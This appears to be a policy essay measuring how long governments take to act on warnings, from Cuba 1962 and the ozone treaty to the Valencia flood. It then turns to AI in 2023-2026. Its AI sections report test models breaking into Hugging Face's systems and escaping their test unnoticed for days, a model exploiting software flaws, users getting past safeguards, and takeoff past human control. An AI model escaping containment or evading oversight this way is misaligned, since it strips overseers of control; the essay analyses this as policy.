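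The principals ordered plans to disrupt al Qaeda's plots. George Tenet, the CIA director, spoke to 20 foreign counterparts, and the agency and its partners moved against suspects in eight countries. On 14 December, customs officers at a ferry port in Washington State noticed that a driver from Canada, Ahmed Ressam, seemed nervous. When they began to search him, he ran. His car held explosives meant for Los Angeles airport.

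The 9/11 Commission concluded that the alert seemed to have "played no role" in Ressam's arrest, although people often cite the arrest as proof that the alert worked. The inspector who stopped him credited training and experience. A third plot, against an American warship in Yemen on 3 January 2000, failed because the attackers overloaded their boat and it sank, and the government did not learn of the attempt at the time. So the Jordanian police deserve credit for acting early on a warning, and the customs officers for doing their ordinary job well. The Americans also acted quickly, but it is much harder to say what their response prevented.

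The millennium alert shows that the government could act against al Qaeda within days, with Clarke and Tenet already in their posts. One likely reason for the speed is that the millennium gave officials a deadline. Another is that police had just caught a cell that included a man who had driven a cab in Boston. After Ressam's arrest, the FBI sought a record number of special wiretaps and briefed the White House far more openly than before, but it went back to withholding written reports once the alert ended.

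### The Cuban missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. Analysts recognised the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of 16 October. On the evening of 22 October, eight days after the flight, he announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. Kennedy took this decisive action before the missiles had done any harm.

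After learning of the missiles in Cuba, Kennedy spent most of the time before he acted choosing a response. He had a few days to think because the Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles. His advisers leaned towards an air strike at first, and he said in a television interview in December 1962 that if they had been forced to act within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen less prudently.

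The eight-day count also excludes an earlier warning. By 23 August John McCone, the CIA director, had told Kennedy that the Soviet Union was probably sending anti-aircraft missiles to Cuba to protect nuclear ones. McCone had no direct evidence, and the nuclear missiles had not yet arrived. On 19 September the CIA's own analysts and those at other agencies formally judged such a deployment unlikely. Max Holland's *The "Photo Gap" That Delayed Discovery of Missiles in Cuba* (2005) attributes the late discovery to officials' decision to keep U-2s away from western Cuba for about five weeks, after one U-2 strayed over Soviet territory and China shot down another.

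The delay was 60 days counted from McCone's warning, and about 87% of it came before the photograph. The crisis resembles the cases it is supposed to contradict in that most of the delay came before clear evidence, but here the evidence arrived before the harm did.

### The ozone treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* in June 1974. They argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any such loss.

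The United States announced a ban on most CFC spray cans in March 1978, less than four years after the first credible warning about ozone loss. This first step was easy because other propellants were available and often cheaper. But manufacturers kept finding more uses for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning, and world production later recovered. Scientists also lowered their estimates of the eventual ozone loss in the early 1980s, which weakened the case for further limits.

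In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later tightened this to a full phase-out. The treaty came 4,828 days, or just over 13 years, after the 1974 paper.

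Scholars disagree about whether the ozone hole was the trigger event. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty rested on theory, because scientists had not yet established what caused the hole. Karen Litfin argued in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole had more influence, because it made the danger seem urgent even to people who officially set the hole aside. If Litfin is right, 853 days, or 18% of the delay, came after the trigger. On Benedick's account, governments agreed to a costly treaty without a trigger. Either way, they acted before CFCs had caused widespread illness, and the hole played no part in the American ban of 1978.

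Thirteen years also seems to have been quick enough to avoid the worst, because the danger took most of a century to develop. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman et al., 2009) simulated a world that never regulated CFCs, in which two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065. The delay still did harm, because CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

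### The year-2000 repairs

The best-known warning of December 1999 was about computers. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Unusually, everyone knew the deadline to the minute.

The programmer Peter de Jager warned of the year 2000 computer problem in a widely read article, *Doomsday 2000*, in September 1993. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton about it on 31 July 1996. Clinton set up a council to direct the federal repairs 553 days later, on 4 February 1998, which left 696 days until 1 January 2000. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion in all on the problem, and very little went wrong when the date changed.

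The small number of computer failures at the start of 2000 could mean that the repairs worked or that there was never much to repair. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued for a version of the second explanation in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Countries and small firms that had done little seemed to have hardly more trouble than those that had spent heavily, so he argued that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait for a failure and then fix it.

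The comparison is good but imperfect, because a firm in Italy that spent nothing could still be running American software that its makers had already repaired, and it may have depended less on computers. There were also real failures. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of tills that crashed when customers used credit cards expiring in 2000. In Britain, a hospital computer that got mothers' ages wrong gave more than 150 pregnant women incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

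The year-2000 problem was probably a real danger for banks, payrolls and other systems that calculate with dates, and much of the remaining spending probably went on machines that would have been fine. If so, the case was partly a success and partly a false alarm. A researcher building a fair sample would often find cases that are hard to classify for this reason.

### Swine flu in 1976

The American swine flu scare of 1976 was a clearer false alarm. In early February a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. On 12 February government scientists identified the virus as a swine flu that seemed related to the one that killed roughly 675,000 Americans in 1918. On 24 March, 41 days later, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country.

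| Date in 1976 | Event | Days after identification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 February | Scientists identify swine flu | 0 |
| 24 March | Ford announces the programme | 41 |
| 15 April | Ford signs the law that pays for it | 63 |
| 12 August | Ford signs a law making the government liable for injuries | 182 |
| 1 October | Vaccination begins | 232 |
| 16 December | Officials suspend vaccination | 308 |

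The programme needed the August law because insurers had refused to cover the manufacturers. Doctors and nurses vaccinated more than 40 million people in eleven weeks. No pandemic came, as the virus had infected about 230 soldiers at the base and then apparently died out. But the vaccine slightly raised the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues (1979) put the extra risk at just under one case per 100,000 adults vaccinated, which implies about 400 extra cases.

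After that, Ford was easy to criticize, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Yet the decision to prepare was reasonable. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a review the government commissioned, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reported that experts privately put the chance of a pandemic between about 2% and 20%. Under the cost-loss rule, even 2% could justify paying for a vaccine against a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

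Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Making it was urgent because production takes months. Injections could have waited for a second outbreak, and by August the southern hemisphere's winter flu season had produced no sign of one. Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu could spread by air travel faster than nurses could give injections, so a stockpile might come too late. That argument was serious in March but weaker by October, and the programme had no point at which anyone had to reconsider.

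Any count of how often governments heed warnings should include the swine flu programme. It was fast and began before any disaster, but the country would have been better off without most of it.

### The Valencia flood of 29 October 2024

In Valencia, the whole delay between warning and action fell within one day. On 29 October 2024, a slow-moving storm of the kind Spaniards call a *dana* flooded towns south of the city. Two years later, the judge investigating the disaster had counted 234 deaths and was still examining five more, according to El Plural's *La jueza de la DANA eleva el recuento de víctimas mortales* (2026).

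Most of the times below come from Ara Balears' *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025).

| Time | Event | Time left until the phone alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 07:36 | The weather agency issues a red warning for part of the province | 12 h 35 min |
| 12:23 | Madrid's representative reportedly offers military help | 7 h 48 min |
| 14:44 | A senior regional emergency official writes that ravines are about to give way | 5 h 27 min |
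| 17:15 | An emergency official proposes a phone alert for one district | 2 h 56 min |
| 18:00 | The Poyo ravine, the cause of most of the deaths, is overflowing | 2 h 11 min |
| 18:36 | The emergency committee decides to send an alert | 1 h 35 min |
| 20:11 | Phones across the province receive the alert | 0 |

Relatives told investigators that water entered streets and houses from about 18:30. Most victims disappeared between 19:00 and 20:00, according to Safe Communities Portugal. The alert then told people to avoid travelling, which did not help people in ground-floor rooms and garages. A second message, at 20:57, told them to stay at home and go to higher floors.

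The regional government had received the warning in the morning, so officials spent most of the day coming to believe it. Carlos Mazón, the region's president, kept to his schedule. At 13:45 he called the local university's decision to cancel classes "excessive", and he later had a long lunch with a journalist.

By the last three hours, officials had accepted that they had an emergency. Ara's *The head of 112 admits that the Spanish government had already considered* describes what delayed them. The emergency committee was watching a dam that might burst on a different river. Members considered telling people to stay indoors and then considered evacuating them. One witness said that Salomé Pradas, the regional minister in charge, doubted that the law allowed an order to stay indoors. The emergency line received 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00, and its overwhelmed staff did not tell the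 committee about the Poyo. When images of the flood arrived after 19:00, the committee widened the area of the alert and debated its wording.

In a ruling of February 2025, the investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, called the alert "notably late" and wrong in content, and said that the deaths were avoidable although the damage to property was not (La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025)). She also rejected the defence that the region lacked information, maintaining that the weather agency and the river authority had supplied enough (Ara's *The DANA judge amends a Civil Guard report* (2025)). By October 2026 she saw "clear indications" that Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, could have prevented deaths in one district of the city (RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026)).

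These are an investigator's findings, and no trial has tested them. Pradas's lawyers say that no protocol existed for using the phone alert and that she took part only in a technical discussion (Particle.news, *Pradas Appeals Ruling to Keep Valencia Flood Case Open*). The regional high court declined to investigate Mazón because it found no solid indications of a crime (Diari València, *TSJCV Confirms Non-Investigation of Former President for DANA and Upholds Immunity*). A parliamentary inquiry in Madrid was still hearing witnesses in June 2026 (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026).

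Hindsight explains less here than in most disasters, because others acted earlier on the same day's information. The university had cancelled its classes the day before. Marco (2026), in *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado*, reports that the mayor of Carlet, a town in the flooded area, told residents to go upstairs an hour and a half before the regional alert.

The region has since become much faster. On 28 September 2025 it sent a phone alert shortly after a red warning and before the storm arrived (Ara, *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*, 2025). When Storm Adam struck in October 2026, officials sent six phone alerts and held four emergency meetings, starting two days before the flooding, according to El Plural's *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026). They ordered about 850,000 people in 145 municipalities to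 stay at home, the measure whose legality had worried Pradas, and police oversaw 2,100 evacuations (García, Talavera and Bonillo, *Lethal Dana Adam prompts lockdown of 850,000 across Valencia and Alicante*, 2026).

Euronews' *At least five killed as Storm Adam batters eastern Spain* (2026) gives the early death toll. The whole difference in deaths should not be credited to the response, since the rain fell on different rivers and towns and residents remembered 2024. But the delay itself clearly changed. In 2024, the emergency committee first met about ten hours *after* the red warning.

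### Japan's automatic warnings

Japan sends out earthquake alerts without waiting for a committee to decide. An earthquake produces a fast, weak wave that travels ahead of the slower one that does most of the damage. When seismometers near the source pick up the fast wave, computers at the Japan Meteorological Agency estimate how strong the shaking will be elsewhere. If the estimate passes a fixed threshold, phones and televisions in the area carry a warning within seconds.

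On 11 March 2011 the public alert went out about nine seconds after the first seismometer detected the Tohoku earthquake. People in Sendai had roughly 15 seconds before the strong shaking began, enough to get under a table, and people in Tokyo had about a minute. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake. Staff prepare these warnings by matching the earthquake to a large set of simulations run in advance, so they do not have to calculate the waves from scratch.

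The agency issued its warning quickly, but its first estimate of the earthquake's size was far too low, and it forecast three-metre waves on parts of the coast where much higher ones arrived. It raised the forecast 25 minutes later, but power cuts kept many people from hearing the new figure. More than 18,000 people died or disappeared. Some had probably felt safe because their sea walls were higher than the waves first forecast. Since 2013 the agency has described the expected waves simply as "huge" when an earthquake is too large for a quick estimate, because a vague warning is safer than a specific height that may be wrong.

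The system also raises false alarms. In August 2013 it warned much of western Japan of violent shaking that never came. Trains stopped, and the agency apologised. A false alarm that delays people by a few minutes is easy to forgive, which is partly why Japan can leave the decision to a machine.

Earthquake alerts suit automation because instruments can confirm an earthquake, but instruments can also measure a river's flow. In Valencia, data on the Poyo's flow were available online as it rose. It would have been technically possible to send an automatic alert to every phone downstream once the flow passed a set level. Such a rule would have caused some false alarms, and somebody would have had to choose the level beforehand.

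### Whether faster dangers get faster responses

The table lists the cases from the shortest interval to the longest.

| Case | Start of the count | End of the count | Interval | Harm visible first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan, earthquake alert, 2011 | First detection | Public alert | 9 seconds | No, for most people |
| Japan, tsunami warning, 2011 | Earthquake | First warning | 3 minutes | No |
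| Valencia, 2024 | Red weather warning | Phone alert | 12 h 35 min | Yes |
| Jordan, 1999 | Intercepted call | Arrests | At most 4 days | No |
| United States, 1999 | Intercepted call | Order to disrupt plots | 8 days | No |
| Cuba, 1962 | Photograph | Blockade announcement | 8 days | No |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Identification of the virus | Ford's announcement | 41 days | One death |
| Year-2000 repairs, US government | Moynihan's letter | Clinton's council | 553 days | Hardly any |
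| Ozone, US spray cans | 1974 paper | Ban | About 3 years 9 months | No |
| Ozone, Montreal Protocol | 1974 paper | Treaty | 13 years 80 days | Disputed |

Governments took years to act on ozone, weeks on influenza and days on terrorists and missiles, so at first sight they seem to act faster when a danger develops faster. The late responses to the housing bubble, COVID-19 and the Valencia flood seem to follow the same pattern.

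Delays are shorter in faster disasters partly because even a government that ignores a warning will usually act once the harm is visible. The delay therefore can't last much longer than the disaster takes to arrive. A flood that builds up in a day can't produce a three-year delay, however slow the officials are. The shorter delays are therefore only weak evidence that officials hurried.

Governments that acted before harm forced them to are more informative. Jordan's police, Kennedy and Taiwan's officials in early 2020 all chose to move within days or weeks, so harm does not explain all of the speed. The threat from al Qaeda was no slower in 2001 than in 1999, but in 1999 officials had a date in mind and met within eight days. In Valencia the danger was about as fast as it could be while still leaving time for a meeting, but for most of the day the people in charge did not treat it as urgent.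 Governments seem to hurry when they believe that time is short, and a fast danger doesn't always convince them that it is.

### What the quick cases had in common

Most of the quick responses dealt with a familiar threat. Japan expects earthquakes, American officials had feared nuclear missiles for years, and al Qaeda had bombed two embassies in 1998. In most cases the government also had a measure ready. The US Navy had been preparing for a possible blockade of Cuba since the start of October 1962, and Jordanian police needed no new powers to arrest people with bomb-making plans. The first step often required few resources, or at least left room to stop. Kennedy could follow a blockade with an air strike, but not the other way round. Usually one person or office could give the order.

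Valencia had most of the advantages on this list and was late anyway. Floods are an old danger there, and one killed at least 81 people in 1957. The phone alert was ready to use and cost almost nothing to send. But the region had no agreed rule about when to send it, so a committee spent the last three hours on questions that somebody could have settled years before. One flood can't prove that the missing rule mattered most, especially since the president was at lunch, but a rule would have made the disputes over law and wording much shorter.

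Conditions that help a government act quickly don't make its decision correct. In March 1976 President Ford faced a familiar disease, influenza, had a well-tested way to make vaccine and could announce the programme on his own authority. He moved quickly, but the pandemic never came.

Ozone depletion was the one largely unfamiliar danger among the successes. Governments agreed on a treaty only after a new theory, a cheap first step on spray cans and more than a decade of further argument. They had time for this only because the ozone layer was thinning slowly.

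## Government response to AI warnings, 2023 to 2026

Nobody yet knows how the warnings about advanced AI will turn out. Dating them now therefore avoids some hindsight bias, but nobody can say which are false alarms. The delay may not have ended, so any measurement of it up to December 2026 is a minimum.

### Which warning to count from

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within days the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assured the public that his government was looking at the matter carefully.

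But officials could not have chosen a measure based on that sentence, because it included no mechanism, date or remedy. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a more specific proposal, telling a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also commissioned a scientific review led by Bengio, which was first published in full on 29 January 2025 as the International AI Safety Report. The report's 96 experts described how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and how people might lose control of AI. They disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

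The January 2025 report is the best starting point for measuring the delay on AI dangers in general. Like Rajan's paper on banking, it described specific ways things could go wrong and reached the officials responsible, though it did not predict when the harm would come. For cyberattacks, April 2026 is a better starting point because the warning then concerned a model that already existed.

### A meeting on the day of the announcement

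On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The same day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest American banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the two officials wanted to be sure the banks knew of the risk and were protecting their systems. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting three days later.

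The delay was zero days counted from the announcement, but the true delay was longer by an unknown amount. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's abilities with American officials, and neither side has said when those talks began. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, treats the meeting as a result of the talks. It also helped that many of the bankers happened to be in Washington already for another event.

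Although the meeting happened quickly, it was not decisive action. Banks were told to take precautions, but other people had to repair the software. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and according to Sullivan & Cromwell, less than 1% of them had fixes by mid-April.

Anthropic itself did more to limit the danger that month by delaying the model's public release and first giving access to about 40 organisations that build or run important software, so they could look for flaws. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described this as Anthropic "agreeing to hold back" the model until officials had worked out what to do. He did not mention any legal power to make the company agree.

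### Three days in June

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called it off. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him explaining that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning the American lead in AI. He signed a narrower order on 2 June, which NOTUS describes as the result of several weeks of deliberation inside the White House.

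Trump's executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for a cybersecurity review, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (Council on Foreign Relations). Companies could decline. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order does not compel them to share information about their latest models. It also disclaims any authority to create licensing requirements, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

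Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Officials then found that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). In a letter on Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees. The letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit them, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), which draws on Reuters. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

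Lutnick's order is the best evidence that a government can act quickly on AI. It came three days after the release and 66 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and its stated reason was a danger rather than a disaster that had already happened. Lutnick used existing export-control law, so he needed no vote in Congress. The Fed and the Treasury similarly relied on existing law in the first days after Lehman failed.

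The order still falls short of decisive action. It applied to two of Anthropic's models and left the company's others available. By 30 June the Commerce Department had authorised release to particular trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In July OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The order also covered only who could use finished models, so it offered no protection against a model that another developer was still testing, and the next serious incident involved such a model.

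### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Most of the dates are public, and Forlini (2026) lists them in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days after the intrusion began |
| --- | --- | --- |
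| 9 July | Intrusion begins | 0 |
| 13 July | Intrusion ends | 4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it | 7 |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff reportedly start to see signs that their models had escaped the test | 9–10 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 12 |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 18 |
| 28 July | OpenAI reveals that it has deactivated a prototype | 19 |

OpenAI went public two or three days after its staff saw the first signs. By then the intrusion had been over for at least five days, so even an instant response could not have stopped it. Most of the delay was in detection. In April the warning had come from a company that had studied its own model, but in July the developer reportedly learned what its models had done only after the victim went public.

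By the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks, OpenAI would have narrowly missed the limits for detection and notification. (Public disclosure is an imperfect stand-in for notification, since OpenAI may have told officials earlier.)

It isn't clear when the American government found out. Reuters reported that Hugging Face told the FBI, but Hugging Face has not said when, and the FBI declined to comment. The credible warning therefore reached the government on 16 July at the latest, when it became public.

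### What Washington did next

On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finished its voluntary framework for evaluating new models but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework carried out the order of 2 June, so it does not count as a response to the July intrusion.

A likelier response came on 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, X and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) lists four layers of control that it asks of companies:

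- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks the monitoring works
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

One aim of the accord is that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is a fair description of what had happened in July. The accord's controls are sensible, but they have no legal force. Trump signed an executive order the same day that does have legal force, but it concerns replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive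 order and industry accord*, 2026).

Developers had a stronger federal obligation to report their safety tests in 2024, before any of the incidents, than they did afterward. In October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's policies as "overreaching and harmful". By December 2026, Congress had passed no law to replace the requirement.

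### Britain's measures of 12 October

Britain was better placed than most countries to notice the danger. In 2023 it founded a body to test advanced models, now called the AI Security Institute. A minister told Parliament in May 2026 that the institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before it was deployed (Westminster Brief).

Ministers were much slower to legislate. In late 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, told a committee that she expected no AI bill that session and pointed to a voluntary agreement on testing (UK Parliament). The next government promised a law. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, was warning that ministers might be holding it back to stay close to the Trump administration. That July a minister repeated the promise in a written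 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a set of government measures on 12 October 2026, 83 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Measure | Status on 12 October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Using AI to find flaws in government systems, after pilots that dealt with over 1,000 | Being extended |
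| Tests of the newest models by the AI Security Institute | Under way |
| Plans for responding to incidents involving AI agents | Work under way |
| Changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI risks, including loss of control | To be explored |
| A system for reporting serious incidents and near misses | To be considered |
| Support for checking developers' safety claims | Details in the coming months |

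Britain was already strengthening its defences and its knowledge of AI models, but binding measures were still only under consideration. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", though he had no power to enforce this.

On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in the British system. The government had no power to restrict or halt the deployment of a model, no legal right to examine one before release, and no rule requiring developers to report incidents. A joint committee of both houses had called for a new law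 and an oversight body in September (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). By then, the minister's written promise of legislation was 498 days old.

Ministers said in October that AI could evade human oversight and that an incident might spread faster than governments are designed to handle. They had plainly accepted much of the warning, so the British delay is mostly at the authorisation stage.

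### Pauses by the companies

The two developers acted within days, while governments took weeks or months. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model, before anyone had misused it, and launched Fable 5 to the public 63 days later. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its prototype and barred its researchers from using it within ten days of its staff first seeing signs of the escape, but after the harm had occurred. The pause probably lost OpenAI less business than Anthropic's did, because the prototype was never meant for sale.

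A company can pause quickly because it holds the evidence and doesn't have to persuade anyone else. But it can also end the pause whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to join. The Commons committee worried most about cases in which a government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, because voluntary cooperation is not guaranteed in those cases. Such a disagreement arose in June. Anthropic called the Commerce Department's order a misunderstanding and took Fable 5 off the market only because keeping it there would have broken the law.

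### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Some governments have set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice specifies the deadlines in days.

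| Rule | Deadline after the developer or operator learns of the incident |
| --- | --- |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| European Union, code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |
| Britain, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (proposed) | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report |

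The British bill was written for cyber incidents at essential services and data centres, not for AI developers, but ministers said in October that they might extend it to AI.

If all of these deadlines had applied to OpenAI, starting from the first signs on 18 or 19 July, the European five-day limit would have expired on 23 or 24 July and the Californian 15-day limit on 2 or 3 August. OpenAI made its public disclosure on 21 July, within both limits and New York's 72 hours. Only a 24-hour rule would have required earlier notice, by one or two days.

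Shorter deadlines would have made little difference, because each deadline runs from when somebody notices the incident, and in July that took nine or ten days. A reporting duty on the victim might have helped more, since Hugging Face knew of the break-in before OpenAI did. The rules may not have covered the incident. California covers a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European code mainly covers models that developers put on the market, and OpenAI's prototype was not on the market.

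What happens after a report is also unsettled, given the lack of criteria for international escalation that Gomez and colleagues found.

### How long the delay has been

The table shows the delay up to the export-control order, for readers who consider it decisive, and up to 5 December 2026, for readers who think decisive action has not yet come.

| Start of the count | Days to the US order of 12 June 2026 | Days to 5 December 2026 |
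| --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on extinction, 30 May 2023 | 1,109 | 1,285 |
| Bletchley declaration, 1 November 2023 | 954 | 1,130 |
| International AI Safety Report, 29 January 2025 | 499 | 675 |
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April 2026 | 66 | 242 |
| OpenAI discloses its role, 21 July 2026 | The order came first | 137 |

The central estimate of the delay in the United States and Britain is 675 days so far, with a range of 137 to 1,285. That is already longer than the delay before the war orders of 2001 and a little over half the delay before the bank rescue of 2008. If the June order counts as decisive action, the central estimate is 499 days, but the order is hard to call decisive because it let the rest of the industry carry on.

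The European Union is a partial exception. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, 795 days after the statement on extinction. From August 2026, the law also allows the European Commission to fine these developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model. On paper, this is the power the Commons committee found missing in Britain. The EU deserves only limited credit for speed, because the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models to a bill already in progress. The power to stop a model is also decisive only if a regulator uses it or a developer changes its plans because of it.

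The time from trigger to action cannot be measured yet because there has been no trigger event. The July intrusion was visible and alarming, but governments could still respond with a voluntary accord and a list of things to consider. The collapse of Bear Stearns in March 2008 was a similar case. This leaves open whether such incidents will prompt stronger action in time.

### The argument for restraint

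Many people think the danger did not justify acting sooner. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. The International AI Safety Report warned that measures governments take early may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

British officials who were reluctant to slow AI in 2024 could also point to expert advice. When Britain held its 2023 summit, the think-tank analysts Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar called its emphasis on existential risk misguided and urged the government not to slow the spread of useful AI (IT Pro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*). A House of Lords committee later argued that a narrow focus on safety could leave the country behind, although its chair, Baroness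 Stowell, also wanted the government to address risks proportionately (Tech Monitor).

The June order shows the harm hasty action can do. Customers everywhere lost access to two models overnight because of a rule about foreigners. Anthropic said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (LBC (2026)). The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its claim is plausible, since people have found ways around the safeguards of most models. The government did not publish the order at the time (Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026)), and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes doubts about whether export-control law authorizes such an order. With a prepared procedure, officials might have dealt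 with the flaw in Fable 5 without cutting off most customers.

These arguments are good reasons not to have banned or licensed models in 2023, but much weaker reasons not to have required developers to report incidents or give the government access for testing. Under the cost-loss rule, officials can take measures this cheap without first settling the argument about extinction. A speaker in the House of Lords made a similar point in June 2026, dismissing the claims that it was too soon to legislate and that a country must choose between regulation and innovation (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

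Defenders of the voluntary approach can fairly say that it worked in April, when Anthropic warned officials and held back its model without any law requiring it, and that a reporting law would hardly have helped in July. But the July intrusion happened because a developer did not know for more than a week what its own models were doing. The Commons committee lists insufficient controls on the training, containment and internal use of models among its ten gaps. Companies agreed to monitor these areas in the White House accord, eleven weeks after the intrusion began, but nothing in the accord lets a government check that they do.

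## What the record implies for a fast AI takeoff

A government can prevent a disaster only if its warning-to-action time is shorter than the time available. With AI, the time available is not the same as the length of the takeoff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), separates the date on which AI gains a particular ability from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. That point could come well before the takeoff ends. A warning could also arrive well before the takeoff begins, and an order to stop takes time to carry out. That gives:

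time available = days of warning before the takeoff + days of takeoff before the point of no return − days needed to carry out the order

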